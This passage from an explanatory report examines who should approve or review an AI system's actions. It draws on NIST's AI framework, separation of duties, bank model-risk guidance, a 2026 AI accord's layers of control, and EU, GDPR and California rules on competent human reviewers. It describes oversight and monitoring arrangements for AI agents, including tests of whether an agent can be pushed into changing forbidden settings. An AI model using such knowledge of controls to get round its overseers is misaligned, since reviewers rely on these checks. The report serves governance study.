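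A limit set in advance also reduces the skill needed to stop a system. Suppose the hospital's pharmacists decide that staff should restore the old dose threshold if warnings for certain drugs fall by more than a set amount. A night-shift operator could then act on the number of warnings without judging the pharmacology. The operator would still need permission to act. NIST suggests documenting whether the person who receives a concern about an AI system has the authority to modify, limit or stop it.

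### What domain experts need to know

In GOVERN 3.1, NIST recommends that a team with varied backgrounds, disciplines and expertise inform decisions about AI risks. MAP 1.2 calls for broad expertise among the people who establish a system's context, and for a record of their participation. NIST adds in the Playbook that these people need the resources and independence for "critical inquiry", and that the benefit of a diverse group comes from how it behaves rather than from the presumed beliefs of its members.

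Someone who informs a decision has less power than someone who approves it. The hospital could have a pharmacist attend every meeting about the dose threshold, and record her attendance, without giving her the power to refuse an unsafe change.

MAP 3.4 concerns how proficient operators and practitioners are with an AI system's performance and trustworthiness. NIST notes that experts who work with a system rarely help design it. They may know little about machine learning or data science and, depending on the application, will probably not need to. Physicians, for example, contribute medical knowledge. NIST considers the challenge in such settings to be using the experts' knowledge rather than teaching them what AI can do.

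The earlier medical experiments support part of this position. Skill in the specialty helped physicians resist wrong advice, and general AI training was not enough to protect them. But medical expertise was not enough either, since even very experienced radiologists sometimes followed wrong advice.

Knowing how models work is different from knowing where a particular system fails. A pharmacist probably doesn't need to know how developers trained the hospital's agent, but she may well need to know that it counts dismissed warnings and has no data on what happened to the patients.

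NIST's suggested actions under MAP 3.4 mostly concern this practical knowledge. They include developing training materials about a system's known limitations, setting up certification for operating it in defined settings, and involving practitioners in prototype testing. Practitioners who have seen a prototype fail may know better what to look for when they approve the system's output.

NIST suggests documenting whether relevant staff are trained to interpret a model's output and to "detect and manage bias in data". This fits less well with NIST's position, because few physicians could detect and manage such bias without learning some data science. That task may suit a specialist in AI failures better.

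### Testing the oversight itself

Under MAP 3.5, organisations should define, assess and document their processes for human oversight. NIST says in the Playbook that, in critical or high-risk settings, it is "of vital importance" to evaluate how well oversight works before deploying the system. It recommends testing under realistic conditions, checking "validity and reliability", and retesting whenever oversight practices change extensively.

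NIST does not prescribe a specific test. The hospital could take 40 past requests, plant a fault in 20 of them and give all 40 to an approver on the normal screen, with the normal amount of time. If the approver rejects 16 of the faulty requests, the measured hit rate is 80%, but with only 20 faults the true rate could plausibly be from about 58% to 92%. The share of the other 20 requests that the approver rejects is the measured false-alarm rate. To check reliability, the hospital could see whether other approvers make the same decisions on the same requests.

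This procedure would test the approver and the screen together, as the hospital needs to do before deployment. If experienced pharmacists also miss most of the faults, the screen may lack the evidence they need. The hospital should repeat the test when a new version of the AI system makes different mistakes, even if the oversight procedure stays the same.

In Appendix C, NIST says it may be useful to collect data on how often people overrule AI systems in use, and why. It also calls for further study of how much power and incentive people have to challenge these systems.

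A reviewer's rate of overruling is hard to interpret by itself. The skilled reviewer in the earlier invented example rejected 8.75% of all proposals, including 40 of the 50 wrong ones. Someone who rejected the same share at random would stop only about four of the wrong ones. The reviewer's reasons are more informative because a colleague can check them against the outcome.

### What an organisation has to add

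Appendix A lists legal, privacy and compliance experts but does not explicitly name security staff. It includes security among the matters that impact assessors examine, and NIST expects those assessors to provide technical, human factors, socio-cultural and legal expertise. MEASURE 2.7 calls for evaluating the system's security and resilience but does not name an evaluator.

Despite the omission, NIST does refer readers to its separate guidance on cybersecurity, and one Playbook suggestion describes multidisciplinary teams that include experts in privacy and security.

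The framework's provisions can still support the division of questions in the hospital example, if the organisation fills in the missing authority:

| Question | People named in Appendix A | Related provisions | What the organisation must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the proposal right in its field? | Domain experts | MEASURE 1.3 and 4.2 | Power to refuse a proposal |
| Can staff run the change and reverse it? | Operators and practitioners | MAP 3.4, MANAGE 2.4 | Who on each shift can stop the system |
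| What can the system and its suppliers get into? | Impact assessors, but no security staff by name | MEASURE 2.7 | A named security approver |
| May the organisation do this? | Legal, privacy and compliance experts | GOVERN 1.1, MAP 4.1 | Whether a legal objection is final |
| Is the remaining risk acceptable? | Senior leaders and the board | GOVERN 2.3, MANAGE 1.1 | Which manager decides, and how much risk they may accept |

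NIST left these details open on purpose so that the framework would focus on outcomes without prescribing one set of requirements for everyone. That is reasonable, because a clinic with six employees cannot appoint the same approvers as a national bank. But an organisation can follow much of the framework and still put the wrong person in charge of an approval.

For example, the hospital could document the duty manager's authority under GOVERN 2.1, train her under 2.2, have its executives accept responsibility under 2.3, and distinguish her role from that of the prescribing doctors under 3.2, but she would still be unable to judge the dose threshold.

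MAP 3.4 and 3.5 are the provisions most likely to expose this role mismatch, because they call on the organisation to assess proficiency and oversight as well as document them. The hospital's assessment would probably reveal the problem if it included a test with planted faults, but would miss it if an auditor only confirmed that a procedure existed.

There is also little direct evidence on whether following the framework improves decisions. In version 1.0, NIST said it would evaluate the framework's effectiveness in future work and encouraged users to evaluate it themselves. The case for the framework's role provisions therefore rests mainly on the reasoning behind them and on experiments with reviewers such as passport staff and radiologists.

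### The revision of version 1.0

NIST is revising version 1.0 of its *AI Risk Management Framework*, according to the framework's overview page. On 7 April 2026, it also released a concept note for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. A profile adapts the framework to a particular sector, technology or use, and NIST published one for generative AI in 2024. The infrastructure profile is meant to guide operators towards specific risk management practices, so it could define roles more precisely than a framework written for every sector.

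Some of the wording about roles may change for political reasons. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to a notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023). The heading of GOVERN 3 includes workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. GOVERN 3.1 and MAP 1.2 both mention demographic diversity alongside disciplines and expertise, so NIST could revise them but keep the advice to consult people with different skills.

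GOVERN 3.2 is also under the diversity heading, although it concerns the roles of overseers and does not mention diversity. NIST could move or renumber it without changing its content. NIST plans to update the Playbook after the framework, so the two may not match in the meantime. An organisation that bases its approval rules on these provisions should copy the relevant text into its own policy and record the version, because "GOVERN 3.2" may later refer to something else.

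## Keeping reviewers independent of builders

A reviewer may understand the evidence and still have a reason to approve a bad proposal. Suppose the pharmacist who reviews the hospital's new dose threshold also set up the AI agent that proposed it, and has promised the doctors fewer interruptions by the end of the month. She knows the pharmacology, but rejecting the threshold would mean breaking her promise and admitting that her agent made a mistake.

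In signal detection terms, a conflict of interest like this would mainly make her less cautious. Suppose it halved the skilled reviewer's hit rate in the earlier invented example, from 80% to 40%. The false-alarm rate would fall from 5% to about 0.3%, but the total loss would roughly double, from 147.5 to about 303. She might also look less hard for problems, which would increase the loss further.

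The hospital would have to change her incentives or ask someone else. NIST's AI framework recommends separating the people who build AI models from those who validate them, and information security and banking have more detailed ways to do it.

### Separation of duties

*Separation of duties* means dividing a task so that nobody can both carry it out and approve it. NIST lists it as control AC-5 in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security and privacy controls. In an accounts department, for example, the clerk who enters a supplier's bank details should not be able to release a payment to that supplier. Fraud then usually requires two dishonest people, and a second person has a chance to catch honest mistakes.

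An organisation can enforce the separation through software permissions. The hospital's system could refuse any approval from the account that submitted the change, so staff would not have to remember the policy at 21:40.

AI agents make it less obvious who carried out a task. If a developer tells a coding agent to write a software change and then approves the result, the log lists an agent as the author and a person as the approver. But the developer chose the task, wrote the instructions and wants the work finished. It is safer to treat the developer as the author and have a colleague approve the change. Having a second agent approve it adds little separation if the same developer configured both agents, or if the first agent can use the second one's account.

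Separation of duties does not ensure that reviewers have the skill to judge a request. The duty manager did not build the hospital's agent and gains nothing from the new threshold, so she satisfies the rule, but she lacks the skill to judge the request.

### From assessment to signature

Under another NIST publication, SP 800-37, an *authorizing official* accepts the risk of running a system on the evidence of an independent assessor. One person establishes the facts and another makes the decision. For the hospital's AI agent, the steps from assessment to signature could be:

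1. The hospital chooses an assessor who did not build the agent, does not run it and has no share in any savings.
2. The assessor writes down what to test and what would count as a failure, before there are any results.
3. The assessor runs the tests. These might include trying to make the agent change settings it should not touch, and restoring an old setting to confirm that this works.
4. The assessor reports the findings, including anything that was impossible to test. The builders can add a reply, but they cannot edit the findings.
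5. The builders fix what they can and set dates for the rest, and the assessor retests the fixes.
6. The authorizing official reads the report, the reply and the list of remaining faults. The official then authorises the agent, authorises it with limits or refuses. Signing means accepting the remaining risk on the hospital's behalf.
7. The hospital monitors the agent, and a major change to it sends the process back to the first step.

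The official can be less independent than the assessor. An executive who wants the savings may be suited to weigh them against the risks, provided the executive also answers for any harm. If the assessor lists ten faults and the executive signs anyway, the record shows who took the risk and what they knew.

This arrangement eases the conflict in NIST's AI guidance between making executives responsible and keeping assessors independent of vested interests. But an executive who picks the assessor can pick a lenient one, so the board could appoint the assessor instead.

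### Effective challenge in banking

Banks rely on models to decide whom to lend to, how to value investments and how much capital to hold. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, told them to subject these models to *effective challenge*. This means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. Effective challenge depends on the reviewers' competence, incentives and influence.

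*Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) explains the competence, incentives and influence that people who challenge a model need. The Federal Reserve issued it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. Competence includes technical skill and familiarity with the business that uses the model. Challengers have better incentives when they are separate from the developers, and when their pay and appraisals depend on how critical and unbiased their reviews are. Their influence comes from explicit authority, standing in the organisation and support from senior management.

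If competence, independence or authority is missing, the other two may achieve little. A competent, independent validator has no effect if the head of lending can ignore the report. A validator with authority may never use it if their bonus depends on the launch date.

According to the 2011 guidance, the purpose of independence is to align people's incentives with the aims of validation, and it is "not an end in itself". Supervisors should judge it by actions and outcomes as well as by reporting lines. They can look at which problems the reviewers found and what management did about them. Repeated changes to models after validation are evidence that the reviewers had influence. A lack of changes is harder to interpret, since the models may have been good to begin with.

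Under the guidance, builders can do some of the validation themselves and are sometimes the best people to do it. An independent party must then review their work critically and carry out further checks. The guidance treats a model's developer as an important source of information, but not an objective one or the only one.

The people who use a model know the business and did not build the model, but their challenge may still be weak, according to the Federal Reserve and OCC. Users concentrate on whatever affects their own results or pay, may see changes as costly, and are less likely to question an output that benefits them. Suppose a lending team earns a commission on each loan, and its credit model underestimates how many borrowers will default. The team sees more approved loans and has no reason to complain until borrowers start to default, perhaps years later.

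Under the guidance, if validation reveals significant deficiencies, the bank should not use the model until it has resolved them, or should use it only under very tight constraints. If the deficiencies are too severe to fix, the bank should reject the model.

### The 2026 guidance and AI

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a text shared with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026.

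The new version of the guidance still calls for effective challenge by people with expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about changes. It discusses incentives separately, as a possible conflict of interest between groups such as model developers and validators. It also says the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how the bank organises its risk management. A bank could read this as permission to have its validators report to the head of development, but it would then have to explain how they remain objective.

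The new guidance is not binding, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

It covers some AI, such as a machine-learning model that estimates the chance of a borrower defaulting. It excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks have to rely on their existing risk management to decide what controls these systems need. The OCC's own bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), said that the supervisors planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

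The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for bank examiners that covers generative and agentic AI. The framework creates no new requirements or supervisory expectations, according to a summary by the law firm Steptoe, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). The National Law Review's summary, *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, lists the framework's six themes as purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance.

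According to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"*, the person who approves an AI system's actions needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to evaluate, reject, change or halt them, and simply clicking a button may not count as meaningful oversight. The framework does not list independence among these requirements, but it includes independent review under assurance, which concerns whether the bank's controls keep working.

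There is a practical case for that division. An employee who approves an agent's payments will often work in the team that uses the agent, and a bank could hardly bring in an outsider for each payment. But a team's targets can discourage its members from rejecting anything, as they did for the staff who processed Robodebt notices. An independent reviewer could check for this by re-examining a sample of approved payments.

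Independent reviewers of generative AI also have to repeat their reviews more often. Steptoe notes that validating a system once may not be enough if its behaviour changes with new prompts, model updates or a supplier's modifications. A bank that buys such a system needs advance notice of these changes and the right to test them.

### The three lines model

The *three lines model* applies the same idea to a whole organisation. The first line does the work and manages its risks day to day. The second, made up of specialists in areas such as risk and compliance, advises the first line and questions its decisions. The third, internal audit, tells the board whether the other two are doing their jobs.

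Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, has applied the model to companies that develop AI. In such a company, the researchers who train a system could also test it, as the first line. A separate risk team would then check whether the tests covered the most dangerous uses. Internal auditors would examine whether the risk team saw the results in time to object, and what happened when it objected.

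The auditors should not redo the risk team's tests, because they would then have to audit their own work. Similarly, under the Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance, internal audit generally evaluates whether a bank's validation is rigorous without duplicating it.

An organisation can fill all three lines with people who lack the necessary skills. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, has separate clauses on roles and competence, and an organisation needs to satisfy both. A risk team may be fully independent of the researchers but unable to ask useful questions because it cannot understand their tests.

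### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies agreed to four layers of control, which the Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes:

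| Layer | Task |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use |
| Internal team | Ensure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems |
| Independent external auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work |
| Independent committee of the board | Oversee the controls, receive reports from the other layers and ensure that the company fixes any problems |

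The first two layers resemble the first two lines of the three lines model. The external auditor adds a reviewer from outside the company, who can report to the board committee. If auditors could report only to the managers who launched an AI model, those managers could withhold unfavorable findings.

None of the four commitments names the person who approves a model's release, or requires a company to delay a release when the auditor finds a serious fault. The committee must ensure that the company fixes problems, but the company could release the model first and fix them later. An auditor's report would have more effect if the company decided beforehand which findings would stop a release, and who could overrule them.

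The accord also leaves much of the audit to the companies. It does not create a common, government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method, according to the Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and the companies will meet regularly to develop standards themselves. Their involvement makes sense because they know their systems best, but it also means that the companies under review will help decide what counts as passing. If each company can also choose its auditor, an auditor who wants to keep the contract has a reason to be lenient.

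Members of the board committee may be independent of management and have the formal authority to demand changes, but they depend on other people for information. In Aghion and Tirole's model, authority is worthless to a principal who learns nothing. Committee members are more likely to learn something the company's managers would have left out if they meet the external auditor without those managers present.

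### Builders know more, outsiders are freer to object

The people who build an AI system know the most about it and have the strongest reasons to pass it. Outsiders have fewer reasons to pass it, but they know less. To stop a fault, a reviewer has to notice it and then act on it, so the hit rate is roughly the chance of noticing multiplied by the chance of acting. These figures are invented:

| Reviewer | Notices a fault | Acts after noticing | Hit rate |
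|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | 90% | 40% | 36% |
| Outsider who sees only documents | 50% | 95% | 47.5% |
| Outsider with access to the system and staff | 70% | 95% | 66.5% |
| Evaluator who works inside the company | 80% | 80% | 64% |

The ranking depends on the figures. A builder who acted on 60% of the faults would have a hit rate of 54%, higher than that of the outsider who sees only documents. Independence is therefore not always worth the loss of knowledge, and an organisation should be wary of choosing a reviewer merely because they have no connection to the project.

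Access rights are the most attractive remedy because they inform reviewers without giving them a reason to be lenient. An outside reviewer might receive the system's logs, a copy to test and permission to question the developers in private. Suppliers may resist, and the Federal Reserve notes that a bank might not receive the code, data or methodology behind a product it buys. A buyer can negotiate access most easily before signing the contract, while the supplier still wants the sale.

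An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside the company for weeks or months. The evaluator can learn things nobody writes down, such as which test the developers stopped running because it kept failing. But an evaluator who works with the developers every day may start to share their hopes for the product, and may need their goodwill to be useful. In the table, the embedded evaluator does better than the outsider with access only if the chance of acting stays above about 83%. An outside employer, a fixed term and a direct line to the board would help keep it there.

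An organisation can also rotate its own staff, so that a developer from one team spends six months reviewing another team's systems. The reviewer already knows how such systems tend to fail. But developers who expect to rejoin their colleagues may hesitate to block those colleagues' work, and two teams that review each other can tacitly agree to go easy on each other. At the least, reviewers should never assess a system they helped to build.

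Paid outside experts can supply skills that the organisation lacks, but they may hope for more work from the same client and so have an incentive to please it. Paying a fixed fee regardless of the result removes only part of this incentive. SR 11-7 called for banks to agree a clear written scope with outside reviewers, which prevents misunderstandings but can also stop an expert from finding the fault. If the hospital hired a pharmacologist to check only whether the 125% threshold suited the most common drugs, the expert could truthfully say yes without examining the dangerous ones. The board or a risk team should write the scope, and the expert should be free to report problems outside it.

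All of these reviewers do better if the builders share what they know. An organisation can ask its developers to list cases where they expect the system to fail, and give the list to an independent reviewer before testing begins. This lets the developers contribute their knowledge without having to block their own project. They will be more candid if managers don't hold a long list against them or use it to assign blame.

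### Organisations too small to separate the roles

A clinic with six employees cannot staff three lines. The physician who chose its AI tool may also be the main user, the only person who understands it, and the one who would have to stop it.

Small organisations can start by separating reviewers from builders for the decisions that matter most. The clinic could pay an outside specialist for a day to assess the tool before anyone uses it, and again after a major update, while its own staff approve individual results. Two clinics could also assess each other's tools, though the assessments would not be worth much unless the tools were similar. Adding a third clinic to the rotation would make it harder for any two to trade favours.

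Bank supervisors have long allowed for differences in size. The Federal Reserve and OCC accepted in 2011 that a small bank relying on a supplier's models might not need its own technical developers, but still expected it to choose models that suited its business. The OCC also says its guidance does not require community banks to validate their models every year. Similarly, a clinic could rely on a supplier's test results after checking that the tests included patients like its own.

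When nobody independent is available, the clinic can limit what the tool may do. SR 11-7 recommended such limits for models that a bank could not fully validate before use. The clinic might let the tool draft letters and suggest appointment times, which staff can easily correct, but not change prescriptions. The physician could also write down in advance how many errors would make the clinic stop using the tool, and ask the receptionist to keep count.

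## Laws that set who may approve or review

The clinic's physician can choose what to let an AI tool do, but some laws restrict who may review its output. The European Union's AI Act and a California law on health insurance require organisations to use competent reviewers. By contrast, the automated-decision provisions of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and California's privacy rules apply when no person is genuinely involved, so an organisation with a competent reviewer can avoid some duties.

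### What the AI Act requires of overseers

The AI Act's rules on human oversight cover high-risk systems, which include those used in hiring, education or law enforcement and those built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Act divides responsibility for oversight between the *provider*, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, which uses it.

Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

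- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop the system in a way that leaves it in a safe state.

A provider can support these abilities with a clear manual, a well-designed screen and a stop button, but it does not choose the deployer's staff. Article 26(2) covers that choice by requiring deployers to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. The European Commission's *Article 26* also sets out a system-level duty. If a deployer has reason to think that a system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend the system and inform the provider and the authorities, so it needs someone who can recognise such a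 risk.

The Act does not define "necessary competence". Article 14 mostly describes knowledge of the AI system, but an overseer may also need to know the field in which it is used. For example, the EDPS's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) suggests that effective oversight might require expertise in radiology for a system that looks for disease in MRI scans, or in finance for one that scores mortgage applicants.

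The TechDispatch says it does not interpret the law, so a deployer could not cite it as a definition. It may still indicate what one regulator, the EDPS, will look for. The EDPS's *Towards trustworthy AI in the EU public administration* (2026) explains that the EDPS is the market surveillance authority for AI systems that EU institutions use, so it is responsible for enforcing the Act there.

Suppose the hospital's AI agent counted as high-risk. The duty manager has authority under hospital policy, and a short course could teach her to read the agent's screen. The hospital might comply if "competence" meant the ability to operate the system, but it would need a pharmacist if the word meant the ability to judge the proposal. The second reading fits the purpose of Article 14 better, because the duty manager would have to recognise a risk to patients in order to prevent it.

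Neither article requires an exam or a professional qualification, and Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. The IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug* reports that teams often point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. A test with planted errors, like the one suggested for the hospital, would be much stronger evidence of competence.

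The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed these rules shortly before they were due to apply. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. After that, a deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

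### Two people to confirm an identification

Article 14(5) sets a more specific rule for remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing their faces with a database. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

As an invented example, suppose two reviewers each confirm 90% of true matches and 30% of false ones. If their errors are independent, both will confirm 81% of the true matches but only 9% of the false ones. If the same lookalikes fool both reviewers, the second check may stop few false matches that the first missed.

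A second reviewer doesn't help separate true matches from false ones if neither reviewer can tell them apart. If each confirms half of the proposed matches at random, both will confirm a quarter of the true matches and a quarter of the false ones. The requirement for competence is therefore at least as important as the number of reviewers. Job experience is poor evidence of competence, since experienced passport staff matched faces no better than untrained people.

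EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A mistaken identification in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception can remove the check from some of the cases where it matters most.

Under Article 26(10) of the Act, police who want to search recorded material for a suspect must get authorisation, in advance or within 48 hours, from a court or from an administrative authority whose binding decisions a court can review. They don't need authorisation to make an initial identification of a potential suspect from objective facts directly linked to the offence.

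Article 5, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets stricter conditions for identifying people in public in real time. A judge or an independent administrative authority must be satisfied, on objective evidence, that the use is necessary and proportionate. In an emergency the police can start without authorisation but must request it within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, the police must stop and delete the results.

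Judges are trained to assess necessity and proportionality, but not to determine whether two photographs show the same person. Where both checks apply, the Act assigns each question to a suitable reviewer. Where national law waives the two-person check, a judge may have approved the search even though nobody competent has confirmed the match. The Act still forbids the police from relying only on the system's output to make a decision that harms someone legally.

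Judges may also need training to use an AI system's output in their own decisions. The TechDispatch describes a tool in the Basque Country that estimates the risk of severe violence by a partner. Police first used it, and courts later adopted it. Judges and officers reportedly often lacked the training to interpret its scores, and some followed them uncritically.

### The weaker duty to support AI literacy

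Article 4 of the AI Act also places a duty concerning *AI literacy* on every provider and deployer, whether or not the system is high-risk. AI literacy means the skills, knowledge and understanding people need to use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks.

Article 4 originally required organisations to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that the people who operate and use AI for them had a "sufficient level" of AI literacy. Since the Omnibus, organisations must take measures to "support the development" of that literacy, but they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual.

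In *AI literacy*, the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur explains that organisations do not need certificates or standardised courses. It still recommends that they keep records, because a lack of AI literacy could count as a failure of care, especially if someone is harmed. Even under the old wording, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, advised that employers did not have to measure their employees' knowledge.

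The duty has applied since 2 February 2025, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. Cabral (2025), writing before the Omnibus, pointed out that the Act's main provisions on fines do not cover breaches of Article 4. Authorities have other enforcement powers, though, and a lack of training could still count against an organisation in a dispute over harm.

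This duty also covers human approvers. Data Protection Report's *AI literacy* (2025), summarising the Commission's answers to common questions, says literacy matters more for humans in the loop because they need to understand the systems they oversee.

The literacy duty differs from Article 26(2), which requires the person overseeing a high-risk system to actually have the necessary competence. A hospital that gives its staff a suitable course has taken a measure to support their literacy, even if one of them learns very little. A general AI course would be weak evidence of competence under Article 26(2), since physicians with 20 hours of AI training still followed faulty recommendations. But until December 2027 at the earliest, authorities can enforce only the literacy duty.

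### Human involvement under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as a refusal of credit. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

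Article 22 therefore does not apply if someone properly reviews a refusal before it takes effect, because the decision is then not solely automated. If a permitted automated decision has already taken effect, the applicant can turn to a human reviewer as a safeguard.

European data protection authorities have a test to stop organisations from avoiding Article 22 with a token reviewer. As summarised in DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), it requires meaningful involvement by a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the outcome. A junior employee who isn't allowed to change a credit decision fails the test even if they understand it, and so does a senior manager who has that power but cannot judge the decision.

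The organisation that controls the data must be able to demonstrate compliance, and a breach of Article 22 can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover. As with the AI Act, there is no set exam for reviewer competence. DLA Piper suggests tracking how often reviewers detect errors and override the system, how quickly they react, and how many appeals succeed.

The TechDispatch reports that an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. An authority would have to know what happened in those cases to tell whether the officers were right to override the system so rarely.

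In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan. Having an employee at the lender make the final decision therefore does not necessarily take the process outside Article 22 if the employee nearly always follows the score.

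The TechDispatch similarly recommends, as good practice, that an organisation treat a system as if it were deciding by itself when operators rely heavily on its recommendations. For example, police in Durham, England, deployed the Harm Assessment Risk Tool in 2017 to estimate the risk that suspects would reoffend. Officers made the final decisions about custody and rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool.

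### Human involvement under California's privacy rules

California's privacy regulator has defined human involvement in more detail. Its rules on automated decision-making technology cover significant decisions about matters such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. From 1 January 2027, businesses that already use the technology for these decisions must notify people, explain how it works and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

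These duties apply when technology replaces human decision-making, or substantially replaces it because the business uses the output without human involvement. For a person's involvement to count, they must:

- know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

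Under the second requirement, a skilled loan officer with full authority would not count if she approved a list of refusals without analysing it. Someone could meet the first requirement by knowing that a score of 620 means "high risk", even if she could not tell whether the score was wrong for a particular applicant. But she would probably need some knowledge of lending to analyse the other information properly.

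The business first judges whether its own reviewers meet the definition. If it decides they do, it does not have to send the notice, and the applicant may never learn there was anything to question. This gives the business a reason to overrate its reviewers. Overrating them would be harder if the regulator could ask for their error rates and records of what they examined.

### The FDA's test for clinical software

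The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies a related test to software rather than to people. Under a 2016 law, some software that advises clinicians is not a medical device, so its maker does not need the FDA's clearance. Among other conditions, the software must let a health professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

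The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. A maker can satisfy the condition by giving clinicians a plain-language account of the patient data the software used, how it reached its recommendation, and how well it performed in testing. Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify, so the earlier tool that looks for bleeding in head scans would be a device.

A pharmacist could easily review a warning that shows the prescribed dose and the recommended maximum, but even an excellent pharmacist would struggle to review a bare "risk score: 87." The test deals with one cause of poor approvals, screens that omit the necessary evidence. It does not establish that the clinician at a particular hospital has the skill to use that evidence or will take the time to read it.

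The FDA's 2022 guidance excluded software for time-critical decisions from the exemption, partly because clinicians in a hurry are more prone to automation bias.

### Cigna's doctors and California's SB 1120

In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, an investigation by Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong into how the health insurer reviewed claims. Cigna's PxDx system compared each test or procedure with a list of the diagnoses for which the company would pay. If they did not match, the system prepared the claim for denial and a company doctor signed off on the denial.

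ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors could sign denials in batches without opening patients' files. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account, saying that the system sped up payment for routine, relatively inexpensive procedures. Although a denial could still leave a patient with the bill, Cigna said the review did not deny anyone care because it took place after treatment.

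PxDx seems to have been a simple matching program rather than advanced AI, but the approval problem is the same. The doctors had medical licences and formal authority, but they lacked time to review each case or were not expected to use it. Reviewing 300,000 denials takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each, but would take 25,000 hours at five minutes each, or roughly two months' full-time work for 70 doctors.

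California passed SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, in 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2025. The law bars AI systems, algorithms and other software tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity, and reserves those decisions for a licensed physician or another licensed health professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues". It covers health plans and insurers that the state regulates, which leaves out most plans that large employers fund themselves.

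California law already had a similar rule about who could deny care. SB 1120 explicitly applied that rule to software, and it requires the clinician to consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. State health plan and insurance regulators enforce the law.

If an insurer had to defend a batch of denials like Cigna's under this law, and the denials were based on medical necessity, it could easily show that the reviewer had a medical licence. It might also argue that any physician is competent to judge a routine blood test. The law does not require the reviewer to have the same specialty as the treating doctor. But even with a qualified reviewer, the insurer would fail the requirement to consider the patient's history and circumstances, because nobody can do that in 1.2 seconds.

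Matching specialties would not have solved this. Suppose a specialist who reads a file catches 80% of wrongful denials and a generalist catches 40%. If each reads only 2% of the files and signs the rest unread, the specialist catches 1.6% of all wrongful denials and the generalist 0.8%. A generalist who read 10% of the files would catch 4%, more than twice as many as the specialist. But a generalist who read every file would still catch only 40%, so specialist knowledge matters most when reviewers have time to use it.

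SB 1120 does not set a minimum time per case or a maximum caseload. A fixed minimum would be crude, because an obvious error may take seconds to spot while a complicated history may take an hour to review. A regulator could still divide each doctor's working hours by the number of denials they signed. This calculation requires no medical knowledge, and an average of a few seconds per denial would justify a closer look at the files.

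### The rules side by side

| Rule | Who must comply | What it requires of reviewers | How an organisation could show it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
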